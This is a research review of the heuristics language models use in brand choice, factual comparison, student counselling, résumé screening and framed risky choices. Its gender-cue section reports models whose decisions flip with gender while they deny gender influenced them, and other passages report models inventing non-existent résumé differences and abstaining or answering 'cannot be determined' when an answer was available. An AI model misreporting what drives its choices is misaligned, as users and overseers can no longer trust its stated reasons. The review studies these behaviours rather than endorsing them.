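In this example, accuracy peaks at 68.1% when the person recognises 60 cities, and every further name lowers it. Goldstein and Gigerenzer call this a less-is-more effect. It occurs whenever α is greater than β, provided that both stay constant as the person learns more names. Smithson (2010) points out in *When less is more in the recognition heuristic* that they usually don't. To allow for such changes, Goldstein and Gigerenzer also simulated a person who learns the names of German cities in order of fame, along with nine facts about each. The effect almost disappeared, though the person was still slightly less accurate with complete knowledge than at some earlier stages. The effect was also tiny among 52 Chicago students, who got 71.4% of questions about German cities right and 71.1% of questions about American ones.

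Recognition can be a good cue because news coverage links it to size. The more inhabitants a German city had, the more often the *Chicago Tribune* mentioned it (a correlation of 0.70), and the more often the paper mentioned it, the more Chicago residents had heard of it (0.79). Recognition correlated with population at 0.60. Training text presumably provides a similar link for language models. But it mentions nearly every city and established brand, so a model can use the recognition heuristic in the strict sense only when a name is missing from that text.

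A mathematical argument also supports giving recognition a large weight when nobody knows how valid the cues are. Suppose recognition has the same positive correlation with each of p other cues, which are uncorrelated with each other. The fixed weights with the smallest worst-case distance from the ideal weights then give recognition √p times the weight of each other cue, or three times with nine other cues. Using recognition alone has the same worst-case distance as ignoring it and weighting the other cues equally.

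In data on the German cities, recognition had an average correlation of 0.29 with nine other cues, while those cues had an average correlation of 0.11 with each other. If every correlation equalled its average, recognition should get about 1.8 times the weight of any other cue. The other nine together would still outweigh it five to one, so the correlations support counting recognition more heavily but give much weaker support for letting it decide alone.

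### Do people go by the name alone?

When 22 Chicago students compared large German cities, they chose the one they recognised over the one they didn't 90% of the time. Oppenheimer (2003) objected in *Not so fast! (and not so frugal!)* that anyone who has heard of Berlin probably also knows it is big, so the students may have used that knowledge rather than recognition alone.

Oppenheimer asked people at Stanford to compare nearby towns, such as Sausalito, with invented cities, such as Heingjing. Participants judged the familiar town to be larger in only 37% of 81 trials. In a second study, the familiar places were known for reasons other than size, such as Chernobyl and Timbuktu, and participants judged them to be larger slightly over 40% of the time, so people evidently consider why they know a name.

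But people don't always abandon recognition when they have other evidence. Goldstein and Gigerenzer taught 21 students that certain familiar cities had no football team in the top division, which suggests a smaller population. The students still chose these cities over unfamiliar ones in 273 of 296 cases. The lack of a team is weaker evidence than knowing that Sausalito is small, so the two results are compatible.

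People also rely on recognition less when it is uninformative. In an experiment on Swiss cities, participants followed recognition in 89% of judgments about population, where its validity was 0.86, but in only 54% of judgments about distance from the centre of Switzerland, where its validity was 0.51.

Oppenheimer's objection applies to language models too. A model may recommend CeraVe because it has often encountered the name or because of what it has learned about the company's products.

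### One real brand among nine invented ones

Chu and Hou tested GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each prompt, in English or Chinese, described a 25-year-old programmer with oily skin and listed ten moisturisers, exfoliants, sunscreens or cleansers, all with 4.5 stars and 5,000 reviews. One product came from CeraVe, Paula's Choice or EltaMD, and the others had invented names such as HelioCure. Chu and Hou had dropped any invented name that the models seemed to have information about. The models favoured the real brand, and did so again in a smaller test with USB cables and batteries, where they chose Anker and Duracell every time.

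The models could choose a brand even if they rarely suggested it themselves. When Chu and Hou asked in Chinese for the five best sunscreen brands, the models named EltaMD at most 20% of the time, but they chose it in every Chinese trial against invented brands. People, too, recognise many more names than they can recall.

Models chose the real brand over an invented one about 97% of the time when the two products' specifications were equally good or equally bad, but only 3% of the time when the invented brand's were clearly better. Models that gave fixed weights to brand and specifications could also produce this pattern, so it doesn't yet show that they fall back on a single cue.

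Chu and Hou also had the models rank ten products. Specifications explained 82.4% of the variation in rank, position in the list 6.5% and brand only 1.2%. But among products with medium specifications, real brands had an average rank of 1.5 and invented ones 5.6. The brand's overall share is small because the test also included products with high or low specifications, which almost entirely determined their rank. Chu and Hou think that medium specifications are ambiguous and so let the brand influence the ranking. However, a product in a ten-way tie would also have an average rank of about 5.6, so "medium" may have meant that a product's specifications were equal to the others'.

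The invented brand won 6% of choices when the ratings were equal and 64% when its rating was 0.1 stars higher, the smallest advantage in the test. Chu and Hou drew a straight line between these two points and estimated that an advantage of 0.075 stars would give it half the choices. However, this average doesn't describe any of the three models. An advantage of 0.1 stars won the invented brand 92% of GPT-4o-mini's choices and 83% of Gemini's, but only 22% of Claude's, and 11% if the prompt was in English. Claude's figure levelled off at 42.5% as the advantage grew, so no rating advantage in the test fully offset its preference for the known brand.

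Since Claude's choices were still mixed at this plateau, it may have used the rating as a yes-or-no cue. But the figure is an average over four kinds of product and two languages, so Claude may have switched completely in some of these cases and never in others.

### When every rival cites a clinical trial

An invented clinical trial also overcame the preference for the known brand. Chu and Hou kept the specifications equal and gave the unknown brand a short text about its work with dermatologists and a peer-reviewed trial with 120 participants. The brand's share rose from about 4% to 73% (99% for Gemini, 69% for GPT-4o-mini and 55% for Claude). Chu and Hou equate the text with an extra 0.17 stars, but this is again an average over the models, and for Claude the text had more effect than any rating advantage tested. When a more boastful version mentioned a Stanford laboratory, an award and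 a 97% recommendation rate, GPT-4o-mini chose the brand 93% of the time, but Claude chose it only 9% of the time.

The claim lost its effect when more brands used it. Chu and Hou went back to lists of ten and gave the same kind of text to one, three, six or all nine of the invented brands. The real brand never had it. The last column below shows what would have happened if every product had a fixed attractiveness and won choices in proportion to it:

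| Invented brands with the claim | Real brand chosen | Expected with fixed attractiveness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | – |
| 1 | 19.8% | 19.8% (used to set the values) |
| 3 | 55.0% | 7.6% |
| 6 | 75.4% | 4.0% |
| 9 | 93.8% | 2.7% |

The real brand did better as more rivals had the claim. When one rival cited a trial, the models chose that rival four times as often as the real brand. When all nine rivals cited one, the models chose the real brand about 136 times as often as any single rival. If the models had given the brand and the claim fixed weights, the real brand would have done worse with each additional rival that had the claim, so they must have given the claim less weight, the brand more, or both. This result is much better evidence of a fallback than the 670 trials.

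Chu and Hou explain that the models return to the familiar name because the claim stops distinguishing the products. But even when nine rivals cited trials, the claim still distinguished them all from the real brand and counted against it. The models may instead have treated a claim repeated in nearly identical words on several products as empty advertising, which would be sensible. Or they may favour whichever product stands out, which is the only one with a trial in one case and the only one without a trial in the other. Giving each rival a different kind of evidence would help separate these explanations.

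Chu and Hou also warn that a brand that makes no such claim becomes invisible. They base this on 1,414 trials in which a rival made the claim and the models never chose an invented brand without it. But the models never chose an invented brand when nobody made the claim either.

### Is fame a fair tie-breaker?

Choosing a recognised brand is often reasonable for the buyer. The listings don't show whether a cream irritates the skin or a sunscreen protects as well as its label promises, and a brand's reputation can stand in for this missing information. There is also some reason to doubt a product with 5,000 reviews if the model's training text never mentions the brand. In this experiment the doubt was justified, since nine of the ten products didn't exist.

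The case is weaker for a real brand launched after the model's training ended, because its name is as unfamiliar to the model as an invented one, however good the product is. Nobody measured which products were better for the programmer's skin, so the recognition validity in this test is unknown. The models would have made the same choices whether it was 0.9 or barely above 0.5.

Companies can also buy recognition through advertising, which works in a similar way to an experiment by Goldstein and Gigerenzer. They showed German participants the names of American cities in repeated sessions. By the fourth week, the participants judged a city they knew only from the experiment to be larger than a completely new one 74% of the time. Goldstein and Gigerenzer's advertising example is Benetton, which became one of the best-known names in the world through shocking images that had nothing to do with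 its clothes. If such campaigns also leave many mentions of a brand in training text, a model may learn that the brand is famous without any evidence that its products are good.

It is also unclear whether familiarity counts in favour of the known brand or unfamiliarity counts against the others. Chu and Hou favour the first explanation because small advantages overcame the preference, and because the preference for Anker was harder to overcome than the one for Duracell. But a small penalty for unfamiliarity would be just as easy to overcome, and Anker cables differ from Duracell batteries in more than brand. With one known name and nine unknown ones, both explanations predict the same choices. A better test would use two real brands, one much more famous than the other.

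Fame helps a product only if the model sees it. Many shopping assistants first run a search and pass a few results to the model. Chu and Hou tested this with a simple search that compares the meaning of texts, and the real brand's average rank was 8.5 out of ten. The model chose the real brand every time when the search passed on all ten products, but the real brand was never among the results when the search passed on only five.

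### Comparing things the model has numbers for

A model that knows the lengths of two rivers shouldn't need to rely on their fame to tell which is longer. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked ten models to compare pairs of items on ten topics, such as which of two rivers is longer, which of two cities has more inhabitants and which of two peppers is hotter. They also asked for each number separately, such as the length of each river. The models came from the Llama, OLMo, Qwen and Mistral families and had between 1 and 32 billion parameters, the values adjusted during training.

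The models often made choices that contradicted their own numbers, and they would have been right considerably more often if they had followed them. The smallest models did barely better than guessing. The scoring may explain part of the gap between the numbers and the choices, because the researchers counted the number closest to the truth when an answer contained several. But Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B had more accurate numbers than some much larger models and still made worse choices, so a lack of knowledge can't be the whole explanation.

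To find out what the models used instead, Lehmann and colleagues had to separate fame from size. Mount Everest is famous because it is the highest mountain, so a model that picks it could be using either. For each comparison, they noted whether the larger item

- had more page views on Wikipedia and related sites,
- came first in the question,
- had a name more closely associated with words such as "longest" or "highest",
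- came out ahead in the model's own numbers.

The researchers drew the same number of comparisons from each of the 16 possible combinations, so every cue points to the right answer exactly half the time and is independent of the other three. If a model is right more often when the larger item is also the more famous one, the difference can't be due to order, association or the model's own numbers.

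They measured the influence of each cue as a risk ratio:

risk ratio = accuracy when the cue is right / accuracy when the cue is wrong

A ratio of 1 means the cue has no influence. If a model is right half the time overall, a ratio of 2 means it is right 67% of the time when the cue favours the correct answer and 33% when it favours the wrong one. A ratio of 1.2 means 55% and 45%. Order had the largest effect of the three surface cues in every model, with a ratio of almost 2 for Qwen3-1.7B. The ratio was about 1.1 to 1.25 for fame and 1.05 to 1.15 for association. The model's own numbers mattered more in larger models, with ratios of around 1.5 for the largest. These ratios depend on how accurate a model is when the cue is wrong, so they are better for comparing cues within a model than for comparing models.

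The models had good reason not to rely heavily on fame. Before the balancing, the more famous item was the larger one in an average of 57% of pairs across the ten topics. The share was 68% for countries and 56% for mountains, but only 24% for the atomic numbers of chemical elements, because light elements such as hydrogen and oxygen are more familiar.

Goldstein and Gigerenzer found much higher recognition validities among 20 residents of Berlin, from 0.64 for the largest seas to 0.95 for the largest Indian cities. The difference is partly because Lehmann and colleagues started from the most viewed entries on each topic, so the models had probably read about both items in most pairs. The recognition heuristic doesn't apply when both names are familiar, and how famous a name is is a poorer guide than whether it is known at all.

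### When do models trust their own numbers?

The largest models followed their own numbers mainly when these were reliable. Lehmann and colleagues examined comparisons in which a model's numbers favoured one item and a prediction from the surface cues favoured the other. The 32-billion-parameter models tended to follow their numbers when the two values were far apart, and the surface cues when the values were inaccurate or changed with the wording of the question. The gap between the two values, on a logarithmic scale, was 0.79 standard deviations larger when these models followed their numbers than when they did not. In the models with about a billion parameters, the difference was only 0.04, so the size of the gap was almost unrelated to whether they followed their numbers.

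Lehmann and colleagues conclude that larger models choose strategically between knowledge and shortcuts. But fixed weights could again produce the pattern, since a small constant bonus for fame changes the choice only when the two numbers are close. A model may also give one length for a river in one answer and use a different length in the comparison, which complicates the analysis.

Under either explanation, the larger models behave more sensibly. When the numbers are poor, it makes sense to rely more on fame, but not on the order of the names, because fame has some validity for most of the topics.

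When the three Qwen3 models wrote out a chain of thought before answering, their accuracy rose by 5 to 9 percentage points, and agreement between their answers and their own numbers rose by almost as much. In the two larger models, the effects of order, fame and association became negligible. In Qwen3-1.7B, order had a smaller effect than before but still mattered, while the effects of fame and association stayed about the same.

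The model's choices often disagreed with its own numbers, which would rarely happen if it simply recalled both numbers and compared them. In the examples that Lehmann and colleagues read, the model sometimes seemed to settle on an answer first and then produce numbers to support it, and sometimes it gave no reasons at all. In some cases, though, the choice was right where the earlier numbers would have given the wrong answer. When the researchers asked Qwen3-32B for the heights of two mountains separately, it put Mount Davis at 2,160 metres and Grand Colombier at 1,686. While reasoning about which was lower, it recalled 1,482 and 1,547 metres and correctly chose Mount Davis. The real heights are 979 and 1,534 metres.

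### An internal signal for familiar names

Some models have internal features that distinguish names they can recall facts about from names they can't. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found these features in Gemma 2 models using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They gave the models the names of basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

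One feature was active mostly for known names, such as LeBron James and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and another mostly for unknown ones, such as the invented player Wilson Brown and "Turquoise Submarine". Both features showed this pattern for all four kinds of name, and the researchers found similar features in Llama 3.1 8B.

To test whether these features affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues changed their strength while a model was answering questions. If x is the model's internal state at some point and d is the direction that represents a feature, they replaced x with

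x + c·d

where c sets the size of the change. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B decline almost every question about unknown names, and it even declined one about a well-known basketball player. Strengthening the "known" feature made refusals slightly less common, and the model then made up facts about Wilson Brown. The larger Gemma model and Llama 3.1 8B reacted in the same way but less strongly. The "unknown" feature also made later parts of the model pay less attention to the name, which is where they normally pick up facts about it.

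Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which circuits distinguish familiar from unfamiliar names and determine whether the model answers a factual question or says it doesn't know. According to IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*, Claude declines unfamiliar questions by default, and "known entity" circuits override this, sometimes when they shouldn't. A familiar name can apparently trigger an answer even when the model lacks the facts to give a correct one.

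These signals resemble human recognition but may not be the same thing. Goldstein and Gigerenzer count a name as recognised if a person has come across it before, even if they know nothing else about it. Ferrando and colleagues classed a name as known if the model could recall facts about it, so the feature they found may track knowledge as much as familiarity.

These experiments also don't show that the features influence choices between options, since the models only answered questions about one name at a time. A direct test would strengthen the "known" feature while a model reads the name HelioCure, and leave the rest of the listing unchanged. If the model then started choosing the invented sunscreen over EltaMD, recognising the name would be enough to explain the preference, without any knowledge of the brand's products.

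## Does vague information about people increase reliance on group membership?

Labels such as "low-income" change language models' judgments of students most when the rest of the description is vague. Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models*, asked six models to act as school counsellors: GPT-5.2, GPT-5-nano, DeepSeek Chat v3.2, DeepSeek Reasoner v3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini Flash 3.5. They wrote 900 short descriptions of students and presented each one 15 times, once calling the person "a student" and otherwise using a label for race and gender, social class or immigrant background.

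The descriptions had nine levels of detail. The barest contained only the label. Three others added neutral background, vague praise ("hardworking and engaged in class") or vague criticism ("inconsistent and sometimes disengaged"). Another three gave average, strong or weak figures for grades and attendance, and the last two combined good figures with bad comments or the reverse. The models answered three multiple-choice questions about each student on a scale from 1 to 4, such as whether the student was heading for the service industry or a professional career. They could not explain an answer or decline to give one.

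The researchers measured bias as the average score with a label minus the average score for "a student". Its absolute value averaged 0.19 points with vague descriptions and 0.07 with concrete figures.

### Which comparisons carry the result?

The evidence is clearest for social class. With only the class label, the models rated low-income students' prospects after graduation 0.59 points below those of an unlabelled student and affluent students' prospects 0.39 points above. The average bias across class labels fell from 0.31 with the label alone to 0.08 when average grades and attendance were added. For race, it fell from 0.15 to 0.06.

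The results for vague criticism are harder to interpret because nearly every labelled group scored higher than "a student". Asian girls scored 0.62 points higher on prospects after graduation, and African American girls scored 0.50 higher. If every label raises the score by about the same amount, the study's measure shows a large bias even though the models treat the labelled groups alike. Adamczyk and colleagues don't say which levels of detail they combined to get 0.19, so part of that figure may reflect the effect of having any label. The class result doesn't have this problem because "low-income" and "affluent" moved the scores in opposite directions.

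As with products, a label with constant influence will change more answers when the model is undecided. The drop from 0.19 to 0.07 therefore doesn't prove that the models gave the labels less weight. Random variation also keeps the average absolute difference above zero. If answers varied independently by about half a point, and each average covered 180 answers, the measured bias would be about 0.04 even without any real bias.

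A fixed influence can't explain why some effects changed direction. On one question, the models rated whether a student's difficulties came from a lack of effort (1) or from external factors (4). With vague praise, their ratings were 0.23 points lower for working-class students than for unlabelled ones, which put more of the blame on effort. With average figures, the ratings were 0.29 points higher for working-class students. For students from immigrant families, the effect went from −0.25 to +0.30. So on this question, the bias was slightly larger with the figures than with vague praise.

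These two descriptions differ in more than precision, though. One describes a hardworking student, and the other describes a student with mediocre grades, which a difficult background might explain. Comparing vague praise with strong grades would test precision better.

The models also differed widely. For 13 of the 14 labels, GPT-5.2's average scores did not differ significantly from those for an unlabelled student. Grok 4.1 Fast had the largest class differences. When the prompt included average grades and attendance, DeepSeek Reasoner still scored labelled students 0.29 points higher on average, while the other models' bias was close to zero.

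### When is it accurate to use the group?

A perfectly accurate judge would also rely more on group membership when individual information is poor. The economist Edmund Phelps put this kind of statistical discrimination into a formula in 1972. Suppose an employer has a noisy test score and knows the average ability in each applicant's group. The best estimate of an applicant's ability is

estimate = R × test score + (1 − R) × group average

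Here R is the reliability of the test, the share of the variation in scores within a group that reflects real differences in ability. The group average stands in for what the test doesn't measure, much as the university's name did earlier for a missing score.

If the group averages are 50 and 54, two applicants who both score 60 get these estimates:

| Reliability of the test | Group averaging 50 | Group averaging 54 | Gap |
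|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 59.0 | 59.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | 56.0 | 57.6 | 1.6 |
| 0.3 | 53.0 | 55.8 | 2.8 |
| 0 | 50.0 | 54.0 | 4.0 |

The gap is 1 − R times the difference between the groups, where R is the reliability. If reliability fell from 0.8 to 0.46, the gap would grow in the same proportion as the bias in the counselling study, which rose from 0.07 to 0.19. We would therefore expect both accurate and prejudiced judges to show a larger bias when descriptions are vaguer. But the formula always predicts a bias towards the same group, so it cannot explain why the bias reversed on the question about effort.

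The estimates are accurate only if the averages describe the actual applicants, who may differ from the wider population because they have already passed some selection. The employer must also know how reliable the test is for each group, since a test that measures one group less well should be given less weight for its members. Finally, the score itself must be fair. If teachers already describe one group's students less favourably than they deserve, lowering the estimate again counts the same disadvantage twice.

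Nobody can check these conditions in the counselling study, because the students were invented. Also, some of the questions asked for advice rather than a prediction. Even if low-income students are less likely to enter a profession, a counsellor who recommends less ambitious plans for that reason may help to preserve that difference.

The gain in accuracy can be small too. Suppose ability has a standard deviation of 10 points in both groups, the groups are equally large and R is 0.3. Taking group membership into account lowers the average squared error only from about 72 to 70. If the employer picks one person at random from each group, the one from the lower-scoring group is more able 39% of the time. But everyone in that group gets an estimate 2.8 points lower than someone from the other group with the same score. A person may reasonably object to this even if the group averages are correct,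 particularly if past discrimination helped produce them.

The law may forbid inferring something about a person from their group, even when the inference is accurate. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled that Los Angeles's water and power department could not make female employees pay more into their pensions than men, even though women live longer on average. The same issue now arises with hiring software. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a federal judge in California allowed class-action claims against Workday, whose screening software allegedly discriminated against Black, female and older applicants. New York City requires bias audits of such tools, and the EU's AI Act classes them as high-risk.

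### The BBQ benchmark

An older test, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), published by Alicia Parrish and colleagues in 2022, lets models answer that they can't tell. Each question is about two people from different groups and is presented first without the information needed to answer it, then with it. In one example, a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old are organising a book club, and the model is asked which of them was forgetful. The right answer is "unknown" until the second version adds that the 22-year-old can't remember some members' names.

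Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model's mistakes follow stereotypes, as *Robust Bias Evaluation with FilBBQ* (2026) explains, so BBQ also has a bias score. For ambiguous questions, *MASCRDM* (2026) gives it as

bias = 100 × (1 − accuracy) × (2r − 1)

where r is the share of stereotyped answers among those that name a person. If a model correctly answers "unknown" 80% of the time and picks the stereotyped person in three quarters of the other cases, its score is 100 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 10. A score of zero means that its mistakes go in both directions equally often, or that it makes none.

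Recent Claude models make almost no mistakes on the ambiguous questions, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1:

| Model | Right when ambiguous | Bias when ambiguous | Right when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 100% | 0.03 | 89.9% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 99.9% | 0.10 | 84.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 0.02 | 82.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.6% | 0.55 | 72.4% |

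If Anthropic used the formula above, about 70% of Claude Sonnet 5's few mistakes on ambiguous questions followed the stereotype. Far more mistakes now occur on the clear questions. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 and 5.1 are slightly more likely to answer "cannot be determined" when the correct answer would confirm a stereotype than when it would contradict one. A model this cautious about stereotypes can fail to use information given in the text.

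Results were more mixed in *PBBQ* (2025), a Persian version of the test. Most models were more accurate and less biased when the context was clear, but a few were notably less accurate.

A model with a good BBQ score may still use group labels in other tasks. BBQ always offers "unknown" as an answer, while the school counsellors had to choose a score. The test has also been public for years, so models may have learned to recognise this kind of question.

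### Choosing between equally good candidates

When two job candidates are equally qualified, some models almost always decline to choose between them, while others usually pick one. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested nine models from 2024 and 2025. They wrote a résumé for a real job advertisement, made a reworded copy with the same qualifications, and gave the two versions names, awards or memberships that suggested different races or genders. The models could choose either candidate or abstain.

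The first three columns below show how often six of the models abstained when choosing between an equally qualified man and woman. Abstaining is only useful if a model can also recognise a better candidate, so the last column shows how often each model chose correctly when one candidate had one more relevant qualification. The ranges cover two sets of résumés.

| Model | Nurse practitioner | Software engineer | Wind turbine technician | Chose the better candidate |
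|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98% | 100% | 100% | 82–88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 96% | 89% | 87–93% |
| GPT-5 | 82% | 100% | 66% | 83–90% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | 98% | 99% | 44–50% |
| GPT-4o mini | 39% | 60% | 18% | 50–59% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28% | 18% | 26% | 64–67% |

Llama 3.3 70B looks excellent in the first three columns, but it abstained in about half of the cases where one candidate was better.

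A model can pick someone unnecessarily without favouring a group. For the wind turbine job, GPT-5 chose the man in 17% of the equal pairs and the woman in another 17%, so it favoured neither. GPT-4o mini chose the man in 33% and the woman in 49%. The models sometimes justified their choice with a difference that didn't exist, such as better formatting.

When the models did choose, they chose White men least often. When awards and organisations showed group membership, the models wrongly preferred White men in 14% of equal pairs and the other three groups in 22–25%. With names alone, the figures were 10% and 11–12%. Castleman and colleagues suspect that training against bias has overcorrected. The awards may also explain part of the difference, because many readers would find an award from an association for White professionals odd, but not one from an association for Black professionals.

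### Small gaps and no gaps

Larger experiments with names have found small effects that vary between models. Gao and colleagues gave 14 models applications for about 6,000 real jobs and asked whether to invite each candidate to a phone interview. Each pair of applications differed only in whether the name was typical of Black or White Americans. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, invited candidates with White-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often. None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured those candidates, and nine favoured candidates with Black-sounding names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points. GPT-5.4-mini, one of the newest, showed no significant difference by race or gender.

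A small average gap can hide a larger number of changed decisions. Llama 3.1 8B favoured Black-sounding names by 3 points on average, but changing the name changed its decision in 15% of pairs. Many of these changes cancelled out, and some may have been caused by the particular name rather than the race it suggests.

In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) signalled candidates' backgrounds by varying only the section on community activities and interests in résumés for professional jobs in Sydney. Nine open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, identified the intended background 76% of the time on average. But when the models rated the candidates' suitability out of 100, minority candidates' scores differed from those of Anglo candidates by less than 0.13 points.

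This null result is compatible with the counselling study, because the résumés contained a lot of relevant information. Every candidate met all the essential criteria and most of the desirable ones. With such a reliable signal, the formula for statistical discrimination also predicts a very small gap.

Seven of the nine models declared a tie in at least 94% of comparisons when they were allowed to. When forced to choose, the models mostly picked the first résumé, and minority candidates appeared to win only 0.39 times as often as Anglo ones. Chen and Xiao attribute this gap to the test itself. However, their tie test compared résumés with and without the extra section, not candidates from two groups. A company that needs a ranked shortlist also forces a choice, so a preference that appears only then could still keep people from being hired.

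None of these hiring studies made the résumés vaguer. The closest is *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026), which asked five older models to estimate salaries for male and female versions of 2,484 résumés. The average estimate was 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male version, depending on the model and on whether it played an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert. When the researchers told the models to use only the name, the gap widened in eight of the ten combinations of model and role. For Mistral as an ordinary recruiter, it rose from $2,088 to $4,846. But the models still had the full résumé, and the instruction may simply have encouraged them to treat the name as important.

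The names were also only part of the cause. The male versions described the candidate with words such as "decisive" and the female versions with words such as "empathetic". A follow-up with 300 résumés and four of the models varied this wording separately from the name, title and pronouns. Masculine wording raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and role, while a male name, title and pronouns raised it significantly in only four.

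### When gender changes the answer and the model denies it

A model's decision can depend on gender even when the model reports that gender had no influence. In *Do Gender Cues Affect LLM Value Trade-offs?*, Liu, Yu and Liu (2026) gave seven models dilemmas in which two people proposed actions that prioritized different values, such as security or independence. The models chose a proposal and stated whether gender had influenced the choice. The researchers then swapped the two people's genders and changed nothing else.

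The swap changed an average of 8.1% of decisions. Each change means that the model sided with the woman both times or with the man both times, and every model sided with the woman more often. The last column shows how often, when its decision had changed, a model had reported "no influence" at least once:

| Model | Decisions changed | Changes favouring the woman | Denied any influence |
|---|---|---|---|
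| GPT-4o-mini | 7.4% | 85% | 100% |
| Qwen3-Max | 5.6% | 97% | 100% |
| Qwen3-14B | 9.4% | 99% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.0% | 98% | 97% |
| GLM4-9B | 5.7% | 86% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.7% | 69% | 7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 9.9% | 78% | 5% |

Some of these changes may be reactions to different wording. Changing both people from men to women altered 5.0% of decisions, although it gave neither proposal an advantage. But reactions to wording alone should favour the man about as often as the woman, and these changes clearly favoured one more often than the other.

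The denials are a clearer example of the mismatch between the attributes models name and the ones that drive their choices, because the prompt asked specifically about gender, the cue that mattered. The two Llama models did acknowledge gender, attributing about 90% of their answers to its "indirect influence". That explanation helps identify the affected decisions only if the models give it less often when gender doesn't change the decision.

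Liu and colleagues also tested Qwen3-Max without the question about gender, and the share of decisions that changed rose from 5.6% to 7.4%. The question may have made the model's decisions slightly more even-handed, but the model's reports were still inaccurate.

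## What do models use when the decisive evidence is removed altogether?

When nothing in a problem favours either option, a model may choose based on whether the text describes the outcomes as gains or as losses. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, described a disease outbreak that threatens 600 people. In the gain version, a safe programme saves 200 people for certain, while a risky one has a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and otherwise saves nobody. In the loss version, 400 people die for certain under the safe programme, while the risky one has a one-in-three chance that nobody dies. Both programmes save 200 people on average in either version, so the wording doesn't indicate which is better.

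Three similar scenarios involved a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire. Each scenario came with seven cards that compared the two options on one point each, such as cost, timing or the worst case. In some runs the model had to choose without any cards, and in others it could read at most two, three or four. It had to name the cards it wanted before seeing any of them. Chandramouli and Gernand collected 11,519 choices from six models, including some on paraphrased scenarios. For the unparaphrased ones, the table shows how many percentage points more often each model chose the safe option under gain wording than under loss wording:

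| Model | No cards | 2 cards | 3 cards | 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

With four cards, GPT-4.1 chose the safe option almost as often under loss wording (96%) as under gain wording (100%). Llama 4 Maverick's rate under loss wording rose from 5% to 68%, still far below its 99% under gain wording. GPT-4o-mini's loss-wording rate rose from 23% to 60% with two cards, then fell to 34% with four, leaving a slightly larger gap between the two wordings than with no cards.

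### Did the cards make the wording matter less?

The drop between no cards and two cards may partly come from a change in the prompt. With no cards, the model read the scenario and answered at once. With cards, it first replied with a list of card names, then read those cards and chose an option. The format was the same for two and four cards, so it can't explain why the gap kept shrinking for GPT-4.1 but grew for GPT-4o-mini.

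The content of the cards is a bigger problem, because most of it counts against the gamble. Only the card on benefits gives an advantage of the risky option, and the models mostly opened the cards on reliability and the worst case. Under gain wording they already chose the safe option nearly every time, so a push towards it could mainly change their choices under loss wording. The gap between the two wordings would then shrink in percentage points even if the wording shifted the log-odds as much as before.

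This is roughly what happened to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its gap fell from 27 points to 7, but in Chandramouli and Gernand's regression, loss wording lowered the log-odds by 2.1 both with no cards and with four. For Qwen3, the effect in log-odds was 5.2 with no cards, 0.4 with two and 3.3 with four, so the influence of the wording itself seems to have changed.

GPT-4o-mini's reversal is harder to explain. It opened the benefits card in 41% of runs with two cards and 86% of runs with four, and seeing the benefits more often might have led it to favor the gamble again. But GPT-4.1's rate of opening that card rose even more, from 12% to 82%, and its gap shrank.

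Most of the gap that remained for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o came from one scenario, the outbreak in which 400 people die for certain. With cards, GPT-4.1 chose the safe option there 73% of the time and GPT-4o 66%, compared with at least 96.7% in every other scenario. The outbreak resembles a famous problem that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981, so the models may have reproduced a familiar answer. The scenario's two wordings are also not quite equivalent, since a promise to save 200 people leaves open what happens to the other 400.

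Chandramouli and Gernand also tested 198 students. When they opened at most one card before deciding, the students chose the safe option 19 percentage points more often in the gain scenarios than in the loss scenarios. There was no clear difference after they opened more cards. But the students chose how many cards to open, and the loss scenarios always came last and covered different topics, so the result doesn't show that opening more cards made people less sensitive to wording.

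### Choosing an answer without the question

Language models do much better than chance on multiple-choice tests even when they can't see the questions. *Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024) showed four models only the answer options from three tests: ARC (school science), MMLU (academic subjects) and HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues). In 11 of 12 combinations of model and test, the model did better than always picking the most common answer letter. Llama 2 got 58.5% of the HellaSwag items right, choosing from four options. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025), GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC, also from the options alone.

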